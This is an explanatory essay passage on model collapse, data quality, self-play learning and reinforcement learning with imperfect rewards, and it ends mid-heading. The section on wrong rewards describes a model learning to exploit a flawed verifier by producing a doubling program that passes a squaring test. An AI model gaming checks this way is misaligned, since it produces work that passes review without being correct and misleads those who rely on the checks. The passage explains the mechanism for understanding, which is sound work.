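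### A bell curve that loses its edges

Suppose the heights of a town's adults follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A program fits a bell curve to the measured heights of 100 of them. It then draws 100 imaginary heights from this curve, fits a new curve to only the imaginary heights, and repeats the process.

The average drifts at random because a sample of 100 heights typically misses the average of its curve by about 1 cm, and later generations cannot correct the error without new data from the town. The expected squared error grows by about 1 cm² per generation. After 100 generations it is about 100 cm², which corresponds to an error of 10 cm.

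The curve also narrows, because errors in its width multiply. If one curve is 10% too wide and the next is 10% too narrow, the second has 1.1 × 0.9, or 99%, of the original width. After 100 generations the standard deviation is typically about 6 cm, and after 500 it is below 1 cm. Unusual heights disappear first. The original curve puts one person in 370 more than 30 cm from the average, while a curve with a standard deviation of 6 cm puts only one in 1.7 million that far out.

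A slight bias speeds this up. Many people calculate the variance by dividing by the sample size, 100, when dividing by 99 would give the right result on average. With that error in every generation, the standard deviation falls to about 3.6 cm after 100 generations instead of 6. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimates accelerate collapse.

The first prominent demonstration came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that if every generation has the same sample size, the width of the bell curve eventually shrinks to zero. They also distinguished early collapse, in which rare cases disappear, from late collapse, in which the model's output barely resembles the original data. Surnames illustrate early collapse. A surname that one person in 1,000 has will be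 missing from 37% of samples of 1,000 people, and once missing, it cannot reappear in later generations.

They then tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, the damage was minor.

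### Keeping the original data

Text generated by models is added to the internet without replacing the older text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing data with accumulating it, by training sequences of small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss on real stories rose steadily. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

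The growing collection's larger size was only part of the reason. In another test, they replaced the old stories with an equally large collection of generated ones, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. The original stories only had to remain in the training data. They did not have to be written by humans, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that the damage from replacement came faster when the models generated text at a low temperature. A low temperature helped the chess models by removing unusual blunders, but over repeated rounds of training it also removes good sentences that are unusual.

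They explained the difference with a simpler model that fits straight-line relationships. Let c be the expected error of the first generation. After n generations, the error is

- c × n if the data are replaced
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they accumulate

After 100 generations, the first formula gives 100c and the second about 1.63c. The second can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.64) times c, because the random errors in later generations' data have less and less effect. The tenth generation's data, for example, make up only a tenth of the accumulated collection, so their errors have a tenth of the effect on the fit and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error.

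Accumulating data therefore prevents runaway damage in this model, but later generations remain somewhat worse than the first. In a test with pictures of faces, quality still declined slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Two groups even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because it had stopped rising.

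Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline as long as real data remain in the mix, but they expect models to lose some rare cases. They also point out that total collapse can take a very long time. In the simplest model, the number of generations it takes is proportional to the amount of data, so with all the text on the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

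*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which progress can halt when as little as 0.1% of the data are synthetic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion can be enough. But halting progress is different from getting worse with every generation. Suppose 0.1% of the heights in a huge collection come from a model whose average is 10 cm too high. As the program collects more heights in these proportions, its average will settle 0.01 cm too high. More data won't reduce that error, but it is tiny. How much such a limit matters depends on how wrong the synthetic data are.

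The most recent theory covers a more realistic case, in which new real data keep arriving but nobody can tell them from generated data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) returned to the bell curve and mixed real and generated data in each new batch. They proved that any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually leads to the right curve. The share can even shrink toward zero if it shrinks slowly enough.

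The error can fall much more slowly when most of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the squared error in the average falls as fast as it would with real data alone, so halving it takes about twice as much data. If nine tenths is generated, halving it takes about 32 times as much, so finding and removing generated text is still worthwhile. The proof assumes that the real data in each batch are a fair sample, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that biased selection can accelerate collapse.

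### Training on junk posts

Human text can do damage too. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four finished language models further training on posts from Twitter (now X). In one version of the experiment, they defined junk as posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and reposts. The comparison set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no likes, replies or reposts. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. Afterwards, all the models received the same brief training in following instructions.

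These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta. Higher is better except in the last row:

| Test | Before | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Picking out the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
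| Risk of obeying harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

Most of the extra mistakes on science questions came from skipped reasoning, where the model either answered immediately or planned several steps and left some out. One would expect this from training on short, punchy posts, whether or not they were true.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues gave the model ten times as many examples of following instructions, totalling almost five times as many tokens as the junk. Its score on the science questions, which had fallen by 20 points, was still 17.3 points below the original. The gap shrank from 22.9 points to 9 on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 on harmful instructions. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less. Pretraining uses far more text than that, so the damage may be less permanent than it looks.

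The effect is strikingly large given that Llama 3's original training data came to about 15 trillion tokens, some 12 million times as many as the junk. But the model was trained on the junk last, with no other data mixed in. In a second version of the experiment, a language model picked out posts with superficial topics or attention-grabbing language. Training on these alone lowered the science score to 67.7, while a mixture with 20% better posts gave 77.6, slightly above the original score. Dilution helped less with the short, popular posts. A half-and-half mixture gave 69.3, still below the comparison group's 72.1.

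### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained some billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 5% and 25% of the total.

Without correction, models trained on more 4chan data generated more toxic text. On one test, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 out of 100 with clean data to 49.5 with 10% toxic data. But the model trained with toxic data was much easier to correct. Li and colleagues used labeled examples to find the patterns of internal activity associated with toxic text, then shifted the model's activity away from them as it wrote.

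Correcting a model by shifting its activity usually makes it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When the loss on that text was nearly equal (2.88 for the model pretrained on clean data and 2.85 for the one pretrained on 10% toxic data), the correction reduced toxicity to 19.8 in the clean model and 8.2 in the other. Training the models to favor preferred answers also worked better after toxic pretraining, with toxicity at 27.5 compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Toxic pretraining hardly improved the results of ordinary training on good examples (37.6 compared with 39.3). Beyond about 10% toxic data, the advantage of shifting the model's activity began to shrink.

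Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions in its internal activity, so concepts share directions. A rare concept overlaps more with others, so suppressing it also suppresses unrelated concepts. In a tiny network built to test this, a concept overlapped less with others as examples of it became more common. A model trained on plenty of abusive text can therefore represent abuse more distinctly, which makes it easier to remove.

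Toxicity was useful in this experiment because people could recognize it and had labeled examples of it. Adding 4chan posts alone would not have made the model less toxic.

### Filtering and rewriting the web

Developers usually discard most of the web before pretraining, which helps at the budgets they work with. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The gain can be modest. It was about one percentage point in the experiment that selected text for epiplexity.

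The best filter keeps more of the data as training runs use more computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by how well they matched a set of tests. For a training run of 10²³ arithmetic operations, it predicted that it was best to keep the top 10% of one collection of web text and the top 30% of another. If the trend for the first collection continued, a run a thousand times larger should keep about 26% of it.

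*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions to see what happens when computing power is no constraint. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute budgets but the best at high ones, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. This is partly because filtering reduces the amount of data, with the strictest filter leaving only about 14 million tokens.

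Large models also tolerated junk added on purpose. Documents made of random strings of letters did them little harm. Documents with their words in random order eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters, except at the largest amount, eight times the ordinary text, where the model had not caught up when training stopped. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together. For example, a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". A large model can apparently recognize a shuffled document and predict it separately, without letting it affect predictions of ordinary text. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, when the model cannot yet tell whether the document is shuffled.

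Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would overtake training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filtering is still worthwhile for now.

Good text is also running short, and some developers use a language model to rewrite poor web pages. *RePro* (2025) describes a method that rewrites pages, discards the results that score badly for quality, and adds the rest to the best original pages. The rewrites are meant to be faithful, so if a page gives the wrong boiling point for a chemical, a perfect rewrite repeats the error.

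### Which flaws persist

As with the chess models, whether a model gets a fact right depends mostly on which answer is most common in its training data. It learns the right answer when the mistakes are scattered, but it can learn a mistake that many passages share. If 30% of the passages on a subject are right and 40% share a single mistake, the model learns the mistake, and more text in the same proportions only makes it more certain. Label errors misled Angluin and Laird's learner in the same way.

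Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would assign the correct solutions a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solutions 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no preference in either case.

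The pattern isn't perfect, because correct solutions were slightly favored, at 55.6%, over those in which one consistent rule changed only the first multiplication. The experiment is also small and mostly about arithmetic. But results from larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, were similar. When these models could learn which wrong answer the text would give, the share of correct answers fell from about 55% to 43%.

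Diluting systematic errors can still keep them from ruining the result. In the example with 40% sharing a mistake, enough new correct passages would restore the right answer. Accumulating data protects against model collapse in a similar way, because each generation's errors become a smaller share of the total. Without the old data, even random errors become systematic, because every later generation inherits them. Von Neumann worried about the same problem in circuits with feedback, where a gate that errs once keeps repeating the error.

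Filtering can remove errors that dilution leaves in place. If a filter catches three quarters of the passages with the shared mistake, the number left for every 30 correct passages falls from 40 to 10, and the correct version is again the more common one. But the filter has to test for that mistake. A filter that selects for good grammar will keep well-written falsehoods. Toxic text was harmless once people could identify it, while training on the short posts produced a habit of skipping steps that nobody corrected at the time.

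Flaws are most likely to persist when many sources share them, they keep returning in the training data, and nobody checks for them. Independent errors, small amounts of junk among good text, and mistakes that a reliable test can catch are much less dangerous. A faulty reward signal in reinforcement learning is also a systematic error, because it pushes every update in the same wrong direction.

### A mistake that nearly every source shares

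If 95 of every 100 passages on the subject repeated the false belief that people use only 10% of their brains, and the other five corrected it, a majority vote would make the false answer even more likely. A low temperature has a similar effect because it favours the most common answer. At a temperature of 0.2, a model that had learned these proportions would give the true answer about once in 2.5 million attempts. Adding more web text, keeping the original data or rewriting the pages would not change the proportions. Krestnikov cites a real example, a 2022 test called TruthfulQA, on which language models repeated falsehoods that are common among people.

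A model could still avoid repeating the myth in two ways. Neurologists may write most of the technical text about the brain, so a model might answer correctly when the question resembles a medical one. The training data also contain evidence against the myth, such as reports of disability after damage to many different parts of the brain. A model could reject the myth by comparing it with those reports, but that would require more than repeating the most common answer.

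Sometimes the sources share the same error, so they can't help correct it. From the 1920s to the mid-1950s, biologists generally believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes. A model trained on the textbooks of 1950 would have learned that number, and experts checking its answers would have approved. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct number, 46, in 1956, after better ways of preparing cells let them see the chromosomes clearly enough to count.

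## Learning from almost nothing by trial and self-play

A learner that never reads a textbook avoids its errors, such as a false chromosome count, but it also misses everything true in the book and has to learn by practice instead. Researchers were trying to build on such minimal foundations even before the field was named artificial intelligence.

### Turing's child machine

In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing described "unorganised machines", some of which were networks of simple units connected at random. He suggested that an infant's cortex starts out as such a machine and that training organizes it. Another of his designs had an incomplete table of instructions. When it reached a situation the table did not cover, it chose an action at random and recorded it provisionally. A "pain" signal from the teacher erased the provisional records, and a "pleasure"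 signal made them permanent. Working on paper, Turing trained a machine of this kind into a universal computer, but he admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child.

Two years later, Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He guessed that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

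In this plan, a person has to judge the machine's behavior, which makes feedback slow. In a game, the rules determine who has won, so a machine can get feedback as fast as it can play.

### How Samuel's program came to beat him

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to be better at checkers than its programmer.

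Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces or control of the center. Samuel supplied the rules and 38 features besides the piece count, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad.

The program learned the weights by comparing its quick score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the quick score was +2 but looking ahead showed that good play led to +6, the first score was probably too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favor deserved more weight. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights this way after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost three times,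 the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. Over the first 28 games, Alpha went from extremely poor play to what people described as "a better-than-average player".

Samuel also had the program memorize positions with their scores. If a search three moves deep ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program had in effect searched six moves ahead. With 53,000 stored positions it played good openings, but its middle game hardly improved.

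Consistency between early and late scores is not enough for learning. Samuel pointed out that a program could be perfectly consistent by just counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes. He prevented this by always including the piece count in the score, with a fixed weight. The program could start with very little else, but this term had to be right, because with its sign reversed the program would have become better and better at losing.

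Samuel had to write the list of features himself because he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. The program beat him, but this was a modest achievement because he was not a checkers master. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that a much improved version still could not outplay masters.

### Backgammon from random numbers

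A neural network can learn its own features. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned backgammon by playing both sides. In the first experiments, it started with random parameters and received only the number of checkers at each point on the board. After each move, the training procedure shifted the network's estimate of White's chance of winning from the previous position slightly toward its estimate for the new one. If the estimates were 50% and 60%, the first went up a little. At the end of the game, the procedure used the actual result in place of the next estimate.

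At first the network played at random, so badly that its games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games it was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. When he gave the new program those features too, it became much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Its analysis also led experts to give up an opening move they had played almost universally for 30 years.

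The program played this well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which can exceed the difference between a good move and a bad one. Tesauro explains that the errors were nearly the same for all the moves it was considering, because the resulting positions were similar. If two moves are worth 0.30 and 0.26 and the network overrates both by 0.15, it still picks the better one, because equal errors don't change which move scores higher.

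The dice also helped by making the games end eventually and forcing the network to deal with many kinds of position. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a program might explore only a small part of the game and settle on "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself.

### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, under the name AlphaZero. All of the programs in this table began with random parameters:

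| Program | Games against itself | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon without hand-made features | 200,000 | Strong intermediate player |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
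| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero, 60–40 |

AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-made features, had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were leading programs for chess and shogi. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute for each move. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, under conditions closer to those of a tournament, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

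DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games played by human Go experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did and played better at first, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day.

### Why self-play works without a teacher

AlphaZero's training repeats five steps:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
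2. A search program uses these numbers to explore 800 continuations, spending more time on moves that look promising. The share of the search that each move received becomes its new probability.
3. The program picks a move using the new probabilities, and goes on in this way until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result. Gradient descent then moves the network's probabilities toward those from the search, and its estimates toward the result.
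5. The updated network plays the next games.

The loss in the fourth step, apart from a small penalty on large parameters, is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where v is the network's estimate, z is the actual result, and p and π are a move's probabilities before and after the search. Suppose the network estimates 0.2 and gives two moves 50% each. The search prefers the first move by 75% to 25%, and the player goes on to win. The loss is 0.8² + 0.69, or 1.33. If training changes the estimate to 0.4 and the probabilities to 70% and 30%, the loss falls to 0.93.

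The knowledge comes from the true results at the end of the game, which search and training carry back to earlier positions. A simpler game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The network starts untrained, but a search from a pile of one or two sticks soon finds a winning move. After training on these results, the network rates such piles as wins for the player to move. A search from three sticks then finds that either move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so three is a loss. From four or five, the player can leave three and win. After enough rounds, the network can learn that every multiple of three is a loss for the player to move, without being given that rule or any examples of expert play.

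Self-play with search can improve a network only if the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search, on a rating scale where a lead of 200 points means winning 75% of games. Search helps partly because it averages the estimates for many later positions, so independent errors tend to cancel. Older chess programs instead assume the best reply at each turn, so the largest single error can affect the choice of move.

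Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and cannot tell from the results which moves were better. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half of the decisive games, even when it plays at random. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to its choice of moves to avoid the narrow strategies that Tesauro warned about.

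### Language models that practice

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model without showing it any worked solutions. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps. Its writing was often hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added some written examples when training the final product, R1.

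People still had to supply the problems for R1-Zero. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model invent its own. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. This provides three kinds of exercise:

- Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
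- Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Given pairs such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, along with a short description, write the program.

The same model then tries to solve the exercises, and the interpreter checks its answers. The model gets no reward for inventing an exercise that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is the share of attempts that fail, so an exercise solved twice in eight tries gives a reward of 0.75. This favors exercises that are hard but possible. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

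They tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems, which the models had not practiced during this training:

| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion parameters | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |

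The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Most of its gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practiced only on code.

Later systems keep this loop but vary the roles and the checking method. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes an optimization problem in words, such as how to divide a factory's machine time between products, along with a mathematical version and code that calls a standard solver. In its other role, the model is given only the description and has to reconstruct the mathematical version and the code. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of challenger and solver.

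Some methods have no reliable checker. *SPADE* (2026) describes one, Self-Questioning Language Models, that starts from only a topic and relies on the majority answer among the model's own attempts. If most attempts shared a mistake, the method would treat it as correct. *SPADE* also describes PasoDoble, which uses a store of knowledge from pretraining text and kept improving beyond the point where an earlier method, R-Zero, levelled off.

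### What "zero" leaves in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of games that AlphaZero was given. Its input and output matched the shape of the board and encoded how the pieces move. The search used the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves. The designers also adjusted the random noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game, and they stopped very long games of chess and shogi and scored them as draws. The exact rules are a great help, though none of this knowledge is advice about good play.

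Few real tasks come with such rules. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules were definite and known, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves for its search, but it still had to practice on the real game.

Learning by trial also depends on how quickly the trials can be run. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to play its 44 million games of chess in nine hours. The same number of one-hour chemistry experiments, run one after another, would take about 5,000 years. A simulator could speed them up, but it helps only as far as its predictions are correct.

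For most language models, "zero data" means no new data after pretraining. Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens before Zhao and colleagues gave them any exercises. Reinforcement learning requires occasional successes, and pretraining makes them likely enough to occur. An untrained network choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Random play in Go does produce successes to learn from, because every finished game has a winner.

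### No free lunch

A learner also needs an inductive bias, but no bias is best for every possible world. Suppose a lamp has three switches, and each switch turns it either red or green. A learner has tried the first two and got red both times. Of the eight possible ways to wire the lamp, two fit what the learner has seen, red-red-red and red-red-green. If all eight are equally likely, predicting red for the third switch is right half the time, and so is predicting green. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalizes this. Averaged over all possible rules with equal weight, every learning method is equally accurate on cases it has not seen.

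The theorem assumes that every possible rule has equal weight, so the evidence never favors one prediction over another. Taken alone, this seems to rule out learning from a minimal foundation, but it would rule out human learning for the same reason. With 1,000 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them has a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of all the colors. An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless lists, where nobody could predict anything.

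In the real world, however, objects persist, nearby things tend to be similar, and the same laws hold from one day to the next. A learner that gives simple rules more weight, as Legg and Hutter did with environments, should do better than chance in such a world. If it considers red-red-red twice as likely as red-red-green, it predicts red after two reds, and it is right two thirds of the time if those odds match the real ones. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that neural networks have a general bias toward simplicity, which helps explain why similar designs work for text, images and many other kinds of data.

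Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how far such a mild bias can go without any pretraining on natural data. They started with two random networks, a generator that writes programs for a very simple universal computer and a learner that tries to predict the programs' output. In principle, there is a program for any computable pattern, but shorter programs are more likely at the start.

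The generator needs a reward for programs that are worth learning from. Cowsik and colleagues compared how each program's output would change the learner's parameters with how those parameters had changed since about halfway through the learner's training so far. The reward was high when the two changes were aligned. Mastered programs get little reward because they produce almost no change, and random noise gets little because it pushes the parameters in unrelated directions. Rewarding unpredictable output would fail because noise is the hardest output to predict.

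The generator soon found programs for recognizable sequences. By round 512 it had produced the Fibonacci numbers, which none of 164 million randomly drawn programs did. During training, the learner steadily improved at predicting text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. It improved much more slowly when trained on randomly drawn programs. After a few examples of strings and their reversals, the learner could reverse a new string with almost 100% accuracy. This result is much more encouraging than that of Su and colleagues, who found no gain when they started two copies of GPT-2 with random parameters.

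These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, tiny by the standards of current language models. Cowsik and colleagues also used samples of web text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, though not to train the networks. Training on human-designed artificial grammars worked better for text and code but worse for images, music and speech. The networks learned general ways to predict, such as copying and continuing a pattern, but could not discover facts about the world by calculation.

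### Rewards that are wrong

A minimal foundation still needs a training signal, and real signals contain errors. Suppose a verifier rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, at random. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − m and a wrong one with probability f, so the average advantage of being correct is

1 − m − f

A verifier's advantage is the probability that it accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has an advantage of 1. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the advantage is 0.7, so training still favors correct answers, but more weakly. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if they add up to more, training favors wrong answers. When both rates equal n, the advantage is 1 − 2n, the same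 factor that Angluin and Laird found for learning from wrong labels.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 5% to 72% on mathematics problems even when 40% of the rewards were reversed. The model reached 75% when all the rewards were correct.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to exploit them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Suppose a program should square a number, but the verifier tests it only with the number 2. A program that doubles its input also returns 4, so it passes. If 1% of the model's first attempts double the number, the verifier looks 99% reliable. But if those attempts always earn a reward and real attempts at squaring earn one 30% of the time, training will make doubling more and more common, and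 the verifier's error rate will rise.

Shao, Li and colleagues found a stranger effect in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. These are the gains on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
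| For a particular wrong answer to each problem | 24.1 |
| At random | 21.4 |

The same training did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the Qwen model had already learned. Shao and colleagues noticed that it reasoned in computer code in about 65% of its answers, and these answers were more often correct. Training raised the share to more than 90%. They traced the effect of random rewards to a limit on how much each update can change the model, which happens to strengthen behaviors that are already common.

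Wu and colleagues suggested another cause in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When they gave the Qwen model the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word about half the time, so it had probably seen many of the problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance. Both explanations are reasons for caution about *Absolute Zero*, whose largest gains were also in Qwen models, while Llama gained only 3.2 points.

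### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), compared models before and after training by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

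Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes those rates to 95% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving the second problem at least once, and the trained model has none. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

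Many attempts can also produce lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found valid solutions among them.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest. Short training may therefore mostly sharpen abilities the model already has, while longer training can add new ones.

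Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to have an ability. If a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. The original model could do every step, but nobody would have seen it produce the whole solution. If one success in a million counts as an ability, then training added nothing, and a Go player who picks moves at random already has the ability to beat a champion.

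## Building what the builders do not understand

AlphaZero's designers knew the rules of chess and how to train a network, but they could not have written down how the finished program picks its moves. They didn't have to, because the rules showed which games it had won. Intelligence has no such rule book, and many people conclude that its builders would have to understand it first. Their argument has three steps:

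1. To build something on purpose, people must know how it works.
2. Nobody knows how intelligence works.
3. So nobody can build an intelligent machine on purpose.

The founders of the field hoped to supply the missing knowledge. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten people. They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write the programs, rather than slow computers. In a 2018 essay, *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the proposal neither describes human intelligence nor argues that a machine could have it.

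The Dartmouth conjecture is weaker than the first step of the argument. It implies that a precise description of intelligence would be enough to build it, while the argument requires that such a description be necessary. A precise account of fermentation would help a baker, but people made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive.

Describing how a system learns is also a much smaller task than describing everything it will know. Gradient descent can be written in a few lines, but a list of what a trained language model has learned would fill many books. The Dartmouth proposal already included networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves.

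"Knowing how it works" can mean knowing what steps to follow, how to recognize success, or how the finished product does its job. Engineers need the first two to choose a procedure, measure the outcome and repeat the process, so the argument is about the third.

### MacKenzie's complaint about Darwin

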